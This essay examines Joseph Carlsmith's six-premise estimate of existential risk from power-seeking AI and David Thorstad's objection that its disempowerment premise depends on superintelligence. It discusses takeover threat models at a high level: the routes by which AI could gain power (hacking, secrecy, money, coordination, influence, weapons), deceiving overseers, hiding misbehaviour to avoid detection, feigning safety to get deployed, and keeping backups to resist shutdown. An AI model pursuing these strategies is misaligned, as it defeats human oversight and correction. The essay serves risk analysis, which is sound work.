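# Whether estimates of existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on superintelligence

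## The six-premise estimate and the assumptions it disclaims

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems will gain and keep power over humans that nobody intended them to have, ending humanity's control over its own future. In this field, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent loss of control with people still alive may be another. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. He meant the estimate not to depend on the most dramatic assumptions about how AI will develop. People disagree about whether he succeeded, and much of the disagreement is about how far the AI systems in his argument have to exceed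 human ability.

The older case for worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Thorstad's reconstruction (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024), an AI system that can improve itself gets better at doing so and becomes superintelligent within days or months. One project then holds a decisive advantage over every rival and can impose its will on the world. Two further claims are that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that power is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). So unless humans take precautions, the system has the means and a reason to take control.

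"Superintelligence" and the "singularity hypothesis" need separate definitions in that argument. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by Bostrom (2009), uses the first term for a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book of the same title defines it slightly more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions set a level of ability, and neither mentions time. The singularity hypothesis is a claim about how AI reaches that level. The essay describes a "seed AI" that designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a still smarter one, each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours.

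Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and the main critic of Carlsmith's argument, defines the hypothesis more strictly. His definition requires self-improvement to produce sustained, accelerating growth until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He takes this scale from the hypothesis's defenders, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A person can therefore reject the hypothesis by rejecting self-improvement as the mechanism, the rate of growth or the level of intelligence that AI eventually reaches.

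### The systems in the argument

Carlsmith set out to state the worry so that readers could see which step they disagreed with. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) presented the draft as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project and cautioned that the views were rough, unstable, and his own, not the institution's.

The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at certain kinds of work that, done very well, confer considerable power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A collection of smaller systems working together can count as a single system.

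Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go-playing program AlphaGo does this. A thermostat does not, and neither does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, because the generator does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

Strategic awareness means that the system's model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would do for it. Such a system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

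*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a March 2022 lecture by Carlsmith, explains that advanced capability means the systems are powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong. Planning and awareness are included because a system without them would have no instrumental reason to seek power. But a system could meet the capability condition by beating every human at hacking and persuasion, even if it were mediocre at everything else, and Carlsmith says explicitly that an APS system need not be a superintelligence.

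### Six premises and their product

The table below uses the short labels that Thorstad (2026) gives the six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. Carlsmith's credence in each premise assumes that all the earlier ones hold, so the right-hand column multiplies the credences down to each row to give his probability that all the premises up to that point come true by 2070.

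| Premise | Credence (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
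| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For the Possibility premise, Carlsmith relied on forecasts that he did not defend at length, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave "transformative" AI by 2070 a probability of more than 65%. He put the Incentives premise at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for much of what people will want from AI. In the lecture, he mentioned running companies, helping to design policy and reasoning over long periods. Most of the other 20% is the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the same work without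 amounting to an APS system.

The alignment premise rests on a distinction between failures of competence and failures of objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed in competence, while one who cleverly steals the firm's money is competent but is trying to do the wrong thing. Misaligned power-seeking is a failure of the second kind, in which a system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. The premise is comparative and does not require that safe systems be impossible to build. It concerns only how a system would behave in the situations it meets after deployment. Carlsmith found the premise hard to judge. He thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. He also thought that pretending to be safe in order to be deployed was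 a fairly specific behaviour, and he could not guess how often it would occur. He therefore gave the premise a probability of 40%.

The fourth premise sets a damage threshold of $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, which Carlsmith equates to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. He allowed a 35% chance that damage would stay below this threshold, because people should be able to learn from smaller incidents first and almost everyone involved would have reasons to avoid a disaster of that size.

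Carlsmith's 40% for the disempowerment premise is his credence that misaligned power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone, given that APS systems exist, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of harm. He stresses the gap between that harm and the loss of everything, and he allows that the world might prevent the catastrophe through "correction", his word for people noticing the behaviour and stopping it before the systems gain or keep the power they seek. The premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so it would be true whether a single system took over or many systems with different objectives, none of them dominant, together disempowered humans.

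The last premise got 95%, with the remark that he had not thought about it very much.

Carlsmith did not treat the result as precise. He would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit all six premises. Using low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that using many premises biases the answer downward, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any one of them. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He had two other doubts that did not fit any particular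 premise. The whole scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and the people he discussed it with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He did not say which premises had changed, and the total could roughly double in many ways. Raising Disempowerment alone from 40% to 78% would be enough. So would raising Possibility to 75% and both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment to 55%, which yields 11%. The difference matters a great deal to a critic of the disempowerment premise, but the note gives no reason to prefer either revision. The only credence for that premise in the revised report is still the 40% from 2021, which was part of a total that Carlsmith no longer holds.

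### Five kinds of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from a lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith noticed that people often assume the risk depends on takeoff being dramatic, and that "dramatic" covers at least five things. A fast takeoff takes little time. A discontinuous takeoff is much faster than one would predict from past trends. A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly the AI system itself, with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and the feedback produces explosive growth for at least a period. Recursive self-improvement is narrower because it involves a particular system improving itself, then using its improved abilities to do so again.

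Some of these assumptions can hold without the others. A takeoff could be fast while still following the existing trend, with several developers at similar levels and AI contributing nothing to its own progress. An intelligence explosion might happen across thousands of systems, none of which improves itself. A system might improve itself a few times and then stall.

Carlsmith says of all five that "serious risks can arise without them", and that he will not assume any of them. His argument therefore doesn't require a particular takeoff speed, though he is explicit that takeoff speed can affect his numbers. If capabilities rise very quickly, people have less time to learn from early failures, society is in greater upheaval, and a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage in ability. He names rapid escalation as one of the main ways correction could fail, and when he explains the 40% he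 says that disempowerment is no foregone conclusion, especially if takeoff is slower. So the 40% is an average over fast and slow futures, but he gives neither the weights nor the separate figures. A reader who is confident of a slow takeoff therefore cannot simply adopt the 40%, and would presumably want a lower number.

### Speed, feedback, concentration and level

All five descriptions concern the transition from the lower level of AI capability to the higher one, and none specifies how high the higher level is. Fast and discontinuous takeoff describe the speed of the transition. Intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement add a feedback mechanism. Concentrated takeoff describes who holds the capability at the end. How far AI finally surpasses humans can vary while speed, mechanism and concentration stay fixed.

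Bostrom himself distinguished how fast AI advances from how capable it becomes, although readers tend to remember the intelligence explosion. The 2014 book includes a slow takeoff, in which the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries. In the earlier essay, Bostrom had already written that the transition to superintelligence would be pivotal whether it was "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar".

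Some arithmetic from Thorstad makes the same point, though he uses it to show how much growth the singularity hypothesis requires. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the figures are only illustrative. If it could be measured on a single scale and grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty. Thorstad says exponential growth of this kind is often too slow to behave like an intelligence explosion, and most advocates have something faster in mind. In the model in Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. But doubling every two years still produces a thousandfold increase, so someone who rejects an intelligence explosion but accepts this slower growth still expects superintelligence.

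Rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capabilities also need not produce AI far more intelligent than humans, because the growth can stop early. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. It was growing so fast that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion. An intelligence explosion could likewise fade when AI is only moderately ahead of humans.

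Speed and level are different things, but an argument that needs a very high level by a fixed date also needs a minimum speed, even if that speed falls far short of an explosion. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, forty-nine years after he published it. Over that time, growth of 2% a year multiplies a quantity by about 2.6. Multiplying it by a thousand requires average growth of around 15% a year, which doubles the quantity roughly every five years.

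Disclaiming an intelligence explosion therefore does not disclaim superintelligence. Carlsmith separately avoids making superintelligence a condition of the argument through his definition of an APS system. But the AI he describes as background is well above human level. In the lecture, he speaks of building agents more intelligent than people, "and maybe vastly more". He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited. In the conclusion of that version, he compares current AI development to building a second advanced species, "potentially much more powerful than we are". A reader may accept the six premises with that species in mind, even though the first premise requires only a system that beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power.

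Doubts about capability could be directed at either Possibility or the disempowerment premise. Thorstad suggests that a sceptic might attack Possibility by questioning whether anyone can build, by 2070, systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. That objection works if "relevantly powerful", the phrase in the premise as Thorstad quotes it, means powerful enough to disempower humanity. It does not work against the 2021 version, where Possibility is true as soon as even fairly weak APS systems are feasible. In that version, only the disempowerment premise can account for any difference in capability between a weak APS system and one able to overcome human resistance permanently. Thorstad's main complaint in the 2024 paper is that this premise lacks adequate support without the assumption that AI systems are vastly superior, as Bostrom's are.

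The first question about the disempowerment premise is whether it requires AI far above human level. If it does, the second is whether Carlsmith says how far above and gives reasons to expect AI to reach that level by 2070.

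## How capable the systems must be, by the report's own text

Carlsmith's full report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), describes AI at several levels of ability. The introduction concerns agents "much more intelligent than humans". The definition of an APS system requires only that a system outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power. In a footnote to the definition, Carlsmith gives a stricter threshold, which he prefers but does not adopt. He sets no level of ability for the disempowerment premise, and discusses what would help or hinder AI systems competing with people for power.

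### The opening picture

Carlsmith claims in the introduction that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world, and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly excludes broader notions such as a general ability to achieve objectives. An agent could therefore be more intelligent than people in his sense and still lose to them, so the claim that intelligence brings power needs a separate argument.

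Part of that argument is that the human brain is far from the limit of what is possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, about ten million times slower than a computer's clock can run. Nerves carry signals at some hundreds of metres a second, about a million times slower than optical signals. A computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons, which Carlsmith takes from Bostrom, make very large differences in ability seem possible. They are weak evidence about what anyone will build by 2070, since computers have had faster components for decades without being more intelligent than people. Even in the introduction, he sometimes describes the milestone more modestly, as agents whose abilities "rival or exceed" our own.

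The other support is an analogy with chimpanzees. Their fate now depends on humans, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent, not stronger. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to create humans, they should have been careful, and perhaps people should be equally careful about creating more intelligent agents. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. An uneducated human alone in the wild might well do worse than a chimpanzee, so culture and technology, rather than intelligence, may explain much of humans' power over chimpanzees. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it.

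The comparison with mice shows that a large lead in intelligence does not always bring dominance. Humans may have become dominant by crossing a threshold, such as the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations, and the size of their lead over chimpanzees may have mattered less. AI systems would start with access to much of that knowledge, but so would the people opposing them, who would also start with existing institutions and weapons on their side.

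In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. He replies that AI systems can also form groups and use technology, and that human organisations are limited by human abilities in ways that wholly artificial ones would not be. But he grants that the opening picture may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his definition of advanced capability implies. This concession matters because people needed a very wide range of abilities to build his examples of what intelligent agency can do, the city of Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. A system that excels only at hacking and persuasion would meet the definition without having that range.

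### A deliberately low bar

Carlsmith designed the definition to pick out systems whose combined power-seeking would be worth treating as a possible route to human disempowerment. They must be able to automate the relevant tasks more or less completely, so occasionally outperforming an expert is not enough. He does not think meeting the definition requires superintelligence, human-level AI or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term he notes people use in several ways).

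In setting this threshold, he chose to err on the side of including weaker systems, and he acknowledges that some of them might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities. In a footnote he explains that he was aiming for a condition closer to "necessary" than to "sufficient" for danger. That is, he cared more that every dangerous system would meet the condition than that only dangerous systems would. He had not yet heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists.

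In the next footnote, Carlsmith says that if he had to be more precise, he would favour a threshold at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He does not think the threats require even this much automation. This threshold is far broader than the APS bar because it covers almost all work, not just some tasks that confer power. It still falls well short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since machines could meet it by being slightly better than people at each job and much cheaper.

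The forecasts behind the Possibility premise also concern something closer to this broader threshold. Cotra's model, which Carlsmith cites, forecasts "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, which in April 2021 gave a median of 54% for human–machine parity by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. Carlsmith's own 65% for APS systems by 2070 is close to the higher of these figures, although his capability requirement is much easier to meet. He may have had stronger systems in mind, discounted the forecasts, or allowed for the extra requirements of planning and strategic awareness, but he doesn't say which.

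Carlsmith refuses to define the systems by their effects. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be transformative, but he points out that disempowerment is the result he is trying to forecast. If he had included it in the definition, the fifth premise would have been easy to defend and the first much harder.

### What a contest for power would depend on

Carlsmith defends the fifth premise mainly in the report's discussion of correction, where he says that whether misaligned power-seeking succeeds depends on how capable the systems are and how much opposition they meet. By the time APS systems exist, people will probably have much better tools for detecting and resisting dangerous AI behaviour, including other AI systems. Misaligned systems with different aims might also hinder each other, although they might cooperate.

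He distinguishes AI that is "better than human" from AI that is "arbitrarily capable", and says that misaligned systems could fall anywhere between the two. He also warns that outperforming the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human collectives using the best technology. The APS bar is therefore a poor guide to the fifth premise, because it compares a system with individuals. A system might be a better hacker than anyone alive and still lose to a government agency with thousands of staff and its own AI tools.

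Carlsmith then lists eleven factors that could decide how far power-seeking gets. He offers them as illustrations, partly to show that even very capable systems face constraints. The last column of the table below shows what an AI system would mainly need in each case: greater ability than its opponents, large numbers of copies, or a favourable position, meaning access and authority that it already has or that people give it. Carlsmith does not sort the factors this way.

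| Factor | What it depends on, according to Carlsmith | Chief need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Computing power, data, and trial and error in the real world | Position |
| Secrecy | How closely governments, companies and labs monitor the system, and how visible its projects are | Ability, or a poorly monitored position |
| Hacking | The quality of cyber defences at the time | Ability |
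| Computing power | Access to chips that are costly, slow to make and in high demand | Position |
| Money | The system's starting position, its abilities and its competitors | Position and some ability |
| Automated infrastructure | How many factories, labs, weapons and power grids run without human labour | Position |
| Human labour | How easily the system can pay, promise, persuade or coerce | Position, especially money |
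| Social influence | Openings to manipulate politics, research, law and institutions | Numbers or ability |
| Technology development | Laboratories, workers, experiments and time | Ability and position |
| Coordination | How well copies share information and act together | Numbers |
| Destructive capacity | Weapons, surveillance, or damage to food, water and other conditions of survival | Position or ability |

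Superior ability matters most for hacking and technology development. In hacking, though, Carlsmith observes that skill "in some absolute sense" matters less than how an attack fares against the defences of its time. A system that far surpasses every human hacker may gain nothing from that skill if defenders use equally good AI. A very large lead would help most in technology development, since a superintelligent system might invent weapons that nobody else understood. But Carlsmith points out that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide.

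Position matters more for money, labour and infrastructure. People with ordinary intelligence already run companies, hire workers and control factories, and a system that has money can pay people without being cleverer than they are. Carlsmith's example of political manipulation is Russia's intervention in the 2016 US election, which people carried out. How much automated infrastructure an AI system could take over depends largely on how much people have automated. So AI could acquire a good deal of power without being superintelligent. It is harder to see how it would then gain permanent power over nearly everyone. States and companies have long held all these assets, and none has gained that kind of power, presumably in part because other states and companies held them too.

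Running many copies of a system could change how it compares with human collectives. Copies may share information and coordinate much better than people do, which Carlsmith considers potentially a substantial advantage. A million copies, each no better than a good employee, might together outperform any human organisation. But they would need computing power, and by then an AI-driven economy would be competing for the same chips, so a system without a favourable position may be unable to run that many.

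Some of the advantages Carlsmith mentions come from being software. In a war, AI systems might have no known location to threaten with retaliation, could keep backups of themselves and would not catch diseases. None of this requires more intelligence than humans have. In the same footnote he says people have a similar kind of advantage, because the world's infrastructure mostly serves human needs. He adds that a system's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling useful goods and services.

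### When the human position becomes tenuous

Carlsmith comes closest to saying what disempowerment requires when he describes a world in which he would consider the human position "tenuous". In that world, practically all the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways, and they drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. He says that this would be dangerous regardless of how takeoff happened, and that it would not require one system to be in charge. His example is that humans dominate chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world, which is a narrower use of the chimpanzee comparison than in the introduction.

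Neither condition mentions superintelligence, but systems would need a lot of ability to drive most growth. A system that was superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else could not do it. The systems would have to carry out a large share of the world's research, engineering and management, which puts them near the threshold Carlsmith favours in his footnote. They wouldn't have to be far better than people at any of this work; it might be enough to be cheaper and available in very large numbers.

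Control is a further requirement. Employees do most of the work in a large company without controlling it, because owners and managers can redirect or dismiss them. Similarly, AI systems could do most of the world's work while people kept the authority to stop them. The systems might gain that authority by outwitting or overpowering the people who hold it, which again raises the question of how capable they must be. Alternatively, people might hand it over gradually.

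Carlsmith makes gradual handover plausible with a thought experiment about chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, develop clean energy and devise winning political strategies. The chimpanzees cooperate when their incentives are right, but would seize power in some circumstances. Anyone who refused to use them would lose elections to people who did, or fall behind them in business and war. With more people relying on them, the chimpanzees would gain more influence and more opportunities to take power. This route requires intense competition and abilities that people cannot easily get elsewhere, but the chimpanzees, or AI systems, need not be vastly more intelligent than humans.

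The first four premises do not establish either condition. They imply that some deployed systems have sought power and together caused a trillion dollars of damage. That could happen while most of the leading systems behaved well and people controlled almost the whole economy. Carlsmith gives no separate probability for moving from that situation to the tenuous position. If misaligned systems already control most growth, people have already lost much of what they would lose under the fifth premise, so the control condition describes a late stage of disempowerment and explains little about how the world reaches it.

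Carlsmith briefly considers worlds in which people share power with a misaligned system because they cannot defeat it or will not accept the consequences of doing so. For example, it may have made too many backups to destroy without shutting down the internet. He calls such a situation dire and doubts that it would last, because a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its power. But unless this arrangement later collapsed, it would not satisfy the fifth premise, which requires a permanent loss.

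### Why people might fail to correct the problem

Much of the remaining support for the fifth premise consists of reasons why correction could fail. One of these, deception, depends heavily on a capability gap. Carlsmith compares early AI systems to children, whose lies adults easily spot, and later ones to adults "much smarter and more strategically sophisticated than yourself". Methods that expose the early systems' lies may not work on the later ones. This argument is good for systems well above human level, but much weaker for systems only slightly better than their overseers, especially if the overseers also have AI tools.

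A related argument assumes less capable systems. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", meaning misaligned power-seeking by weaker, still controllable systems. More capable systems may produce fewer of them, because they can predict which attempts people will detect. A system with roughly human-level ability could understand its overseers well enough to do this. He suggests that a system might learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught. The period of obvious misbehaviour could then be short even if AI progress were gradual.

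Other reasons hardly depend on capability. Preventing misaligned behaviour may make systems more expensive or less useful, so careful developers would lose ground to reckless ones. Fixing a visible symptom may leave the cause in place, as when penalties for lying teach a system to tell only lies that people won't detect. Carlsmith also compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. But he also notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. A frightening AI incident could similarly lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans.

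These arguments make it plausible that a problem with misaligned AI would persist, but the fifth premise also requires the problem to keep growing. Societies have never eliminated cybercrime, for instance, but it has not disempowered them. Carlsmith seems to answer that AI capabilities will keep increasing while methods of control fail to keep up, since he stresses that a solution must scale "adequately and competitively with increasing capabilities". So the systems that finally disempower humanity may be far more capable than the first APS systems, or than those that caused the first trillion dollars of damage. The danger begins at the low bar, but the defence of the premise relies on progress beyond it, and Carlsmith does not say how much.

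### What the 40% averages over

Although the argument is takeoff-agnostic, meaning that it assumes no particular kind of takeoff, the 40% that Carlsmith gives the disempowerment premise averages over fast and slow ones. If *f* is the share of fast takeoffs among futures in which the first four premises hold, the credence should satisfy

0.40 = *f* × P(disempowerment given fast takeoff) + (1 − *f*) × P(disempowerment given slow takeoff).

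If half of those futures involve a fast takeoff, and the chance of disempowerment in the fast ones is 60%, then the chance in the slow ones must be 20% for the overall figure to be 40%. If only a quarter are fast, with a 70% chance of disempowerment, the chance in the slow ones is 30%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but both fit what Carlsmith wrote, so two people could agree on 40% while disagreeing considerably about the danger in a slow takeoff.

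The same reasoning applies to capability level. The 40% covers both futures in which the systems barely qualify as APS and futures in which they are superintelligent, and the premise is presumably much more likely to be true in the latter. Conditioning on the fourth premise helps Carlsmith somewhat by removing some of the weakest systems, since harmless ones do not cause a trillion dollars of damage. But many moderately capable systems could together cause that much damage and still be far too weak to overcome organised human resistance. In explaining the number, Carlsmith stresses how far a trillion dollars of damage is from complete disempowerment. Beyond that, he says only that matters would look dire by then and that the world might get its act together, but far from certainly would. These are judgements about how people would respond, and they don't specify how strong the systems are.

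In the March 2022 lecture, Carlsmith said that a "slow rolling catastrophe" is still a catastrophe. He thought it fairly likely that people would be well aware of the problem and press ahead anyway. He was not encouraged by the response to COVID-19, which had disappointed some people he knew who worked on pandemic prevention. These remarks, too, concern human competence more than AI capability.

In the lecture, Carlsmith also partly explained how his total later rose above 10%, which the note of May 2022 leaves open. He said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, but had not settled on new figures. His credence in disempowerment had therefore probably risen above 40%. Raising his credence in each of the four premises by a fifth, for example, would have put disempowerment at 48% and the total at nearly 11%. He did not connect the change to any new view about how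 capable the systems would be.

### The shorter version

The shortened report appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) four years after the original, but Carlsmith had already released it online in March 2023 as *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. That was before Thorstad's 2024 paper, so unless Carlsmith revised it for the book, it cannot be a reply to Thorstad's criticism.

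When Carlsmith announced the shorter version, he summarized the case by quoting a passage from its conclusion. The passage does not use the term APS. He writes that creating "powerful AI agents" will more likely than not become feasible within his lifetime, but he does not say how powerful, apart from comparing them with a second advanced species. In place of the fifth premise, he says it is plausible that all efforts to contain and correct the problem will fail, which is the same kind of reason he gave for the 40% in 2021. He gives no separate credence for that step. He sounds more alarmed, writing of "very little room for error", but he sets no stricter capability threshold here to go with the higher overall estimate.

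## The philosophical criticism of the disempowerment premise

Thorstad's objection to the disempowerment premise takes up about a page near the end of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Most of the paper argues that self-improving AI is unlikely to keep accelerating, because good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks stall growth and physical limits constrain it. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument for existential risk loses much of its support, since it relies on superintelligence emerging quickly. Carlsmith's argument does not rely on that assumption, and Thorstad commends attempts to do without it. But he thinks these attempts face three hurdles that the older argument avoided. Their proponents must show that AI could become dominant when others have time to react, that less powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that the problem is urgent.

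### Time to react and time to wait

In Bostrom's account, the first superintelligence can form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level. If superintelligence takes decades rather than days to emerge, other projects can compete for power, and people can study AI and respond to it. Bostrom accepts this, and Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects slower progress must work harder to show that AI could form a singleton.

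Carlsmith's premise doesn't require a single dominant AI system, but time to react would help people against many systems as well as against one. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people under attack from an AI system would use whatever other AI they controlled, which might narrow the gap even if it were less sophisticated than the attacker. If no single system had a decisive advantage, people might also ally with some systems against others. Whether those systems would agree depends partly on whether people had anything to offer them and whether AI systems could make more reliable agreements with each other than with humans. Slower progress makes a world with several competing systems more likely, so it probably lowers the chance of disempowerment without ruling it out.

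The disempowerment premise could be true even if nobody had reason to act on it yet, so urgency is a separate question. Thorstad argues that safety research on current systems may be irrelevant to later ones, just as techniques developed for logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. He adds that future generations may be richer and better informed, with fewer pressing problems such as extreme poverty. He says these points apply insofar as the threat is more distant, and it isn't clear that the threat in Carlsmith's argument is. AI can become better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power well before it becomes superintelligent. The danger is more distant only if it requires superintelligence and superintelligence arrives slowly.

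### Mundane abilities and nuclear arsenals

Thorstad's most important point is that Carlsmith does not argue in enough detail that AI would be able to disempower humanity. Bostrom credits a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers", which would let it overcome human opposition almost by definition. Thorstad says that Carlsmith replaces these with more mundane abilities and assets: hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. He writes that showing how these could lead to existential catastrophe would require "much more sustained and detailed argument than has been presently provided". In a footnote, he gives Carlsmith as the example, saying that Carlsmith "does not argue extensively" for the claim that such powers would enable AI to permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

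The footnote is right about the amount of argument, but it overstates Carlsmith's claim, since he doesn't say that having the things on his list would be enough. Thorstad also says that someone needs to *demonstrate* that AI will be powerful enough, which is more than a 40% credence requires. That credence still needs some support, though, and a reader who doubts that AI will be vastly superhuman could finish Carlsmith's report without learning why it should be 40% and not 10%.

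Thorstad, citing Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), says people increasingly agree that even an attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. So an argument for existential risk from AI has to show that AI could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential, not just that it could cause financial disasters, manipulate people or misfire weapons.

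This argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes that AI could end human control because it could do terrible damage. It also weakens one item on Carlsmith's list, because a system that seized every missile on Earth might still lack the means to disempower humanity.

But the comparison measures destruction, not the loss of power that the premise describes. After a nuclear war, the survivors could try to rebuild without the weapons acting against them. Misaligned AI systems could survive their own attack and keep preventing people from recovering, so they might cause a permanent loss with much less destruction. They might even cause it with very little, just as people can lose control of a government in a coup that kills hardly anyone.

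Permanently disempowering nearly everyone could be harder than killing most people, however. AI systems would have to detect resistance, suppress it and maintain their own supplies of chips and electricity, without ever losing control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain control of the rest of the world, although it didn't attempt to. Thorstad's phrase about permanently curtailing humanity's potential covers this kind of control, but the nuclear comparison gives little idea of how much ability it would take.

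Thorstad also criticised Carlsmith's report in Parts 6 to 8 of his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", as listed in *Blog update* (Thorstad 2024). He says there that much of his academic work is significantly better than his blogging, and that his papers cover most of the AI risk topics on which he is comfortable speculating. The papers are therefore a fairer guide to his considered view.

### Three versions of the charge

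The claim that Carlsmith's premise "depends on superintelligence" could mean three things. The logical version is that the premise cannot be true unless some AI system is superintelligent. The evidential version is that Carlsmith's reasons for the premise persuade only people who already assume superintelligence. The psychological version is that Carlsmith had superintelligence in mind when he gave the premise a probability of 40%.

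To establish the logical version, a critic would have to rule out every way in which weaker systems could disempower people. Thorstad doesn't attempt this, and by saying that an argument must "work harder", he allows that it might succeed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give three reasons why AI systems that seek power might get it. The systems might be far more capable than people, they might be far more numerous, or people might hand power to them because they are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones. Only the first requires a very large lead in ability, so the critic would have to rule out the other two.

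The evidential version comes closest to what Thorstad wrote. He says that his objection about ability doesn't apply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, so he accepts that cognitive superpowers would make AI able to cause a catastrophe. He also says that nobody has shown that mundane abilities would. This implies that a reader who assumes superpowers has an adequate reason to think AI *could* cause a catastrophe, and a reader who doesn't assume them lacks one. But Thorstad's main criticism is that an argument is missing, not that Carlsmith relies on superpowers without admitting it. If the premise concealed an assumption of superintelligence, anyone who rejected superintelligence would have to reject the premise too. Carlsmith or somebody else could complete the argument without assuming anything about superintelligence if it is only incomplete.

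Thorstad doesn't discuss what Carlsmith was imagining. The evidence for the psychological version comes from Carlsmith's own writing, which compares AI to a second advanced species, and only Carlsmith could confirm it. If he did, the premise might still be true and well supported, but people who expect weaker AI shouldn't use his 40% estimate.

A single coherent scenario in which weaker AI permanently disempowers people would refute the logical version of the criticism. Answering the evidential version requires reasons to think that AI with modest abilities would overcome realistic opposition with roughly the probability Carlsmith assigns, because a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely.

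### From doubting the singularity to doubting the premise

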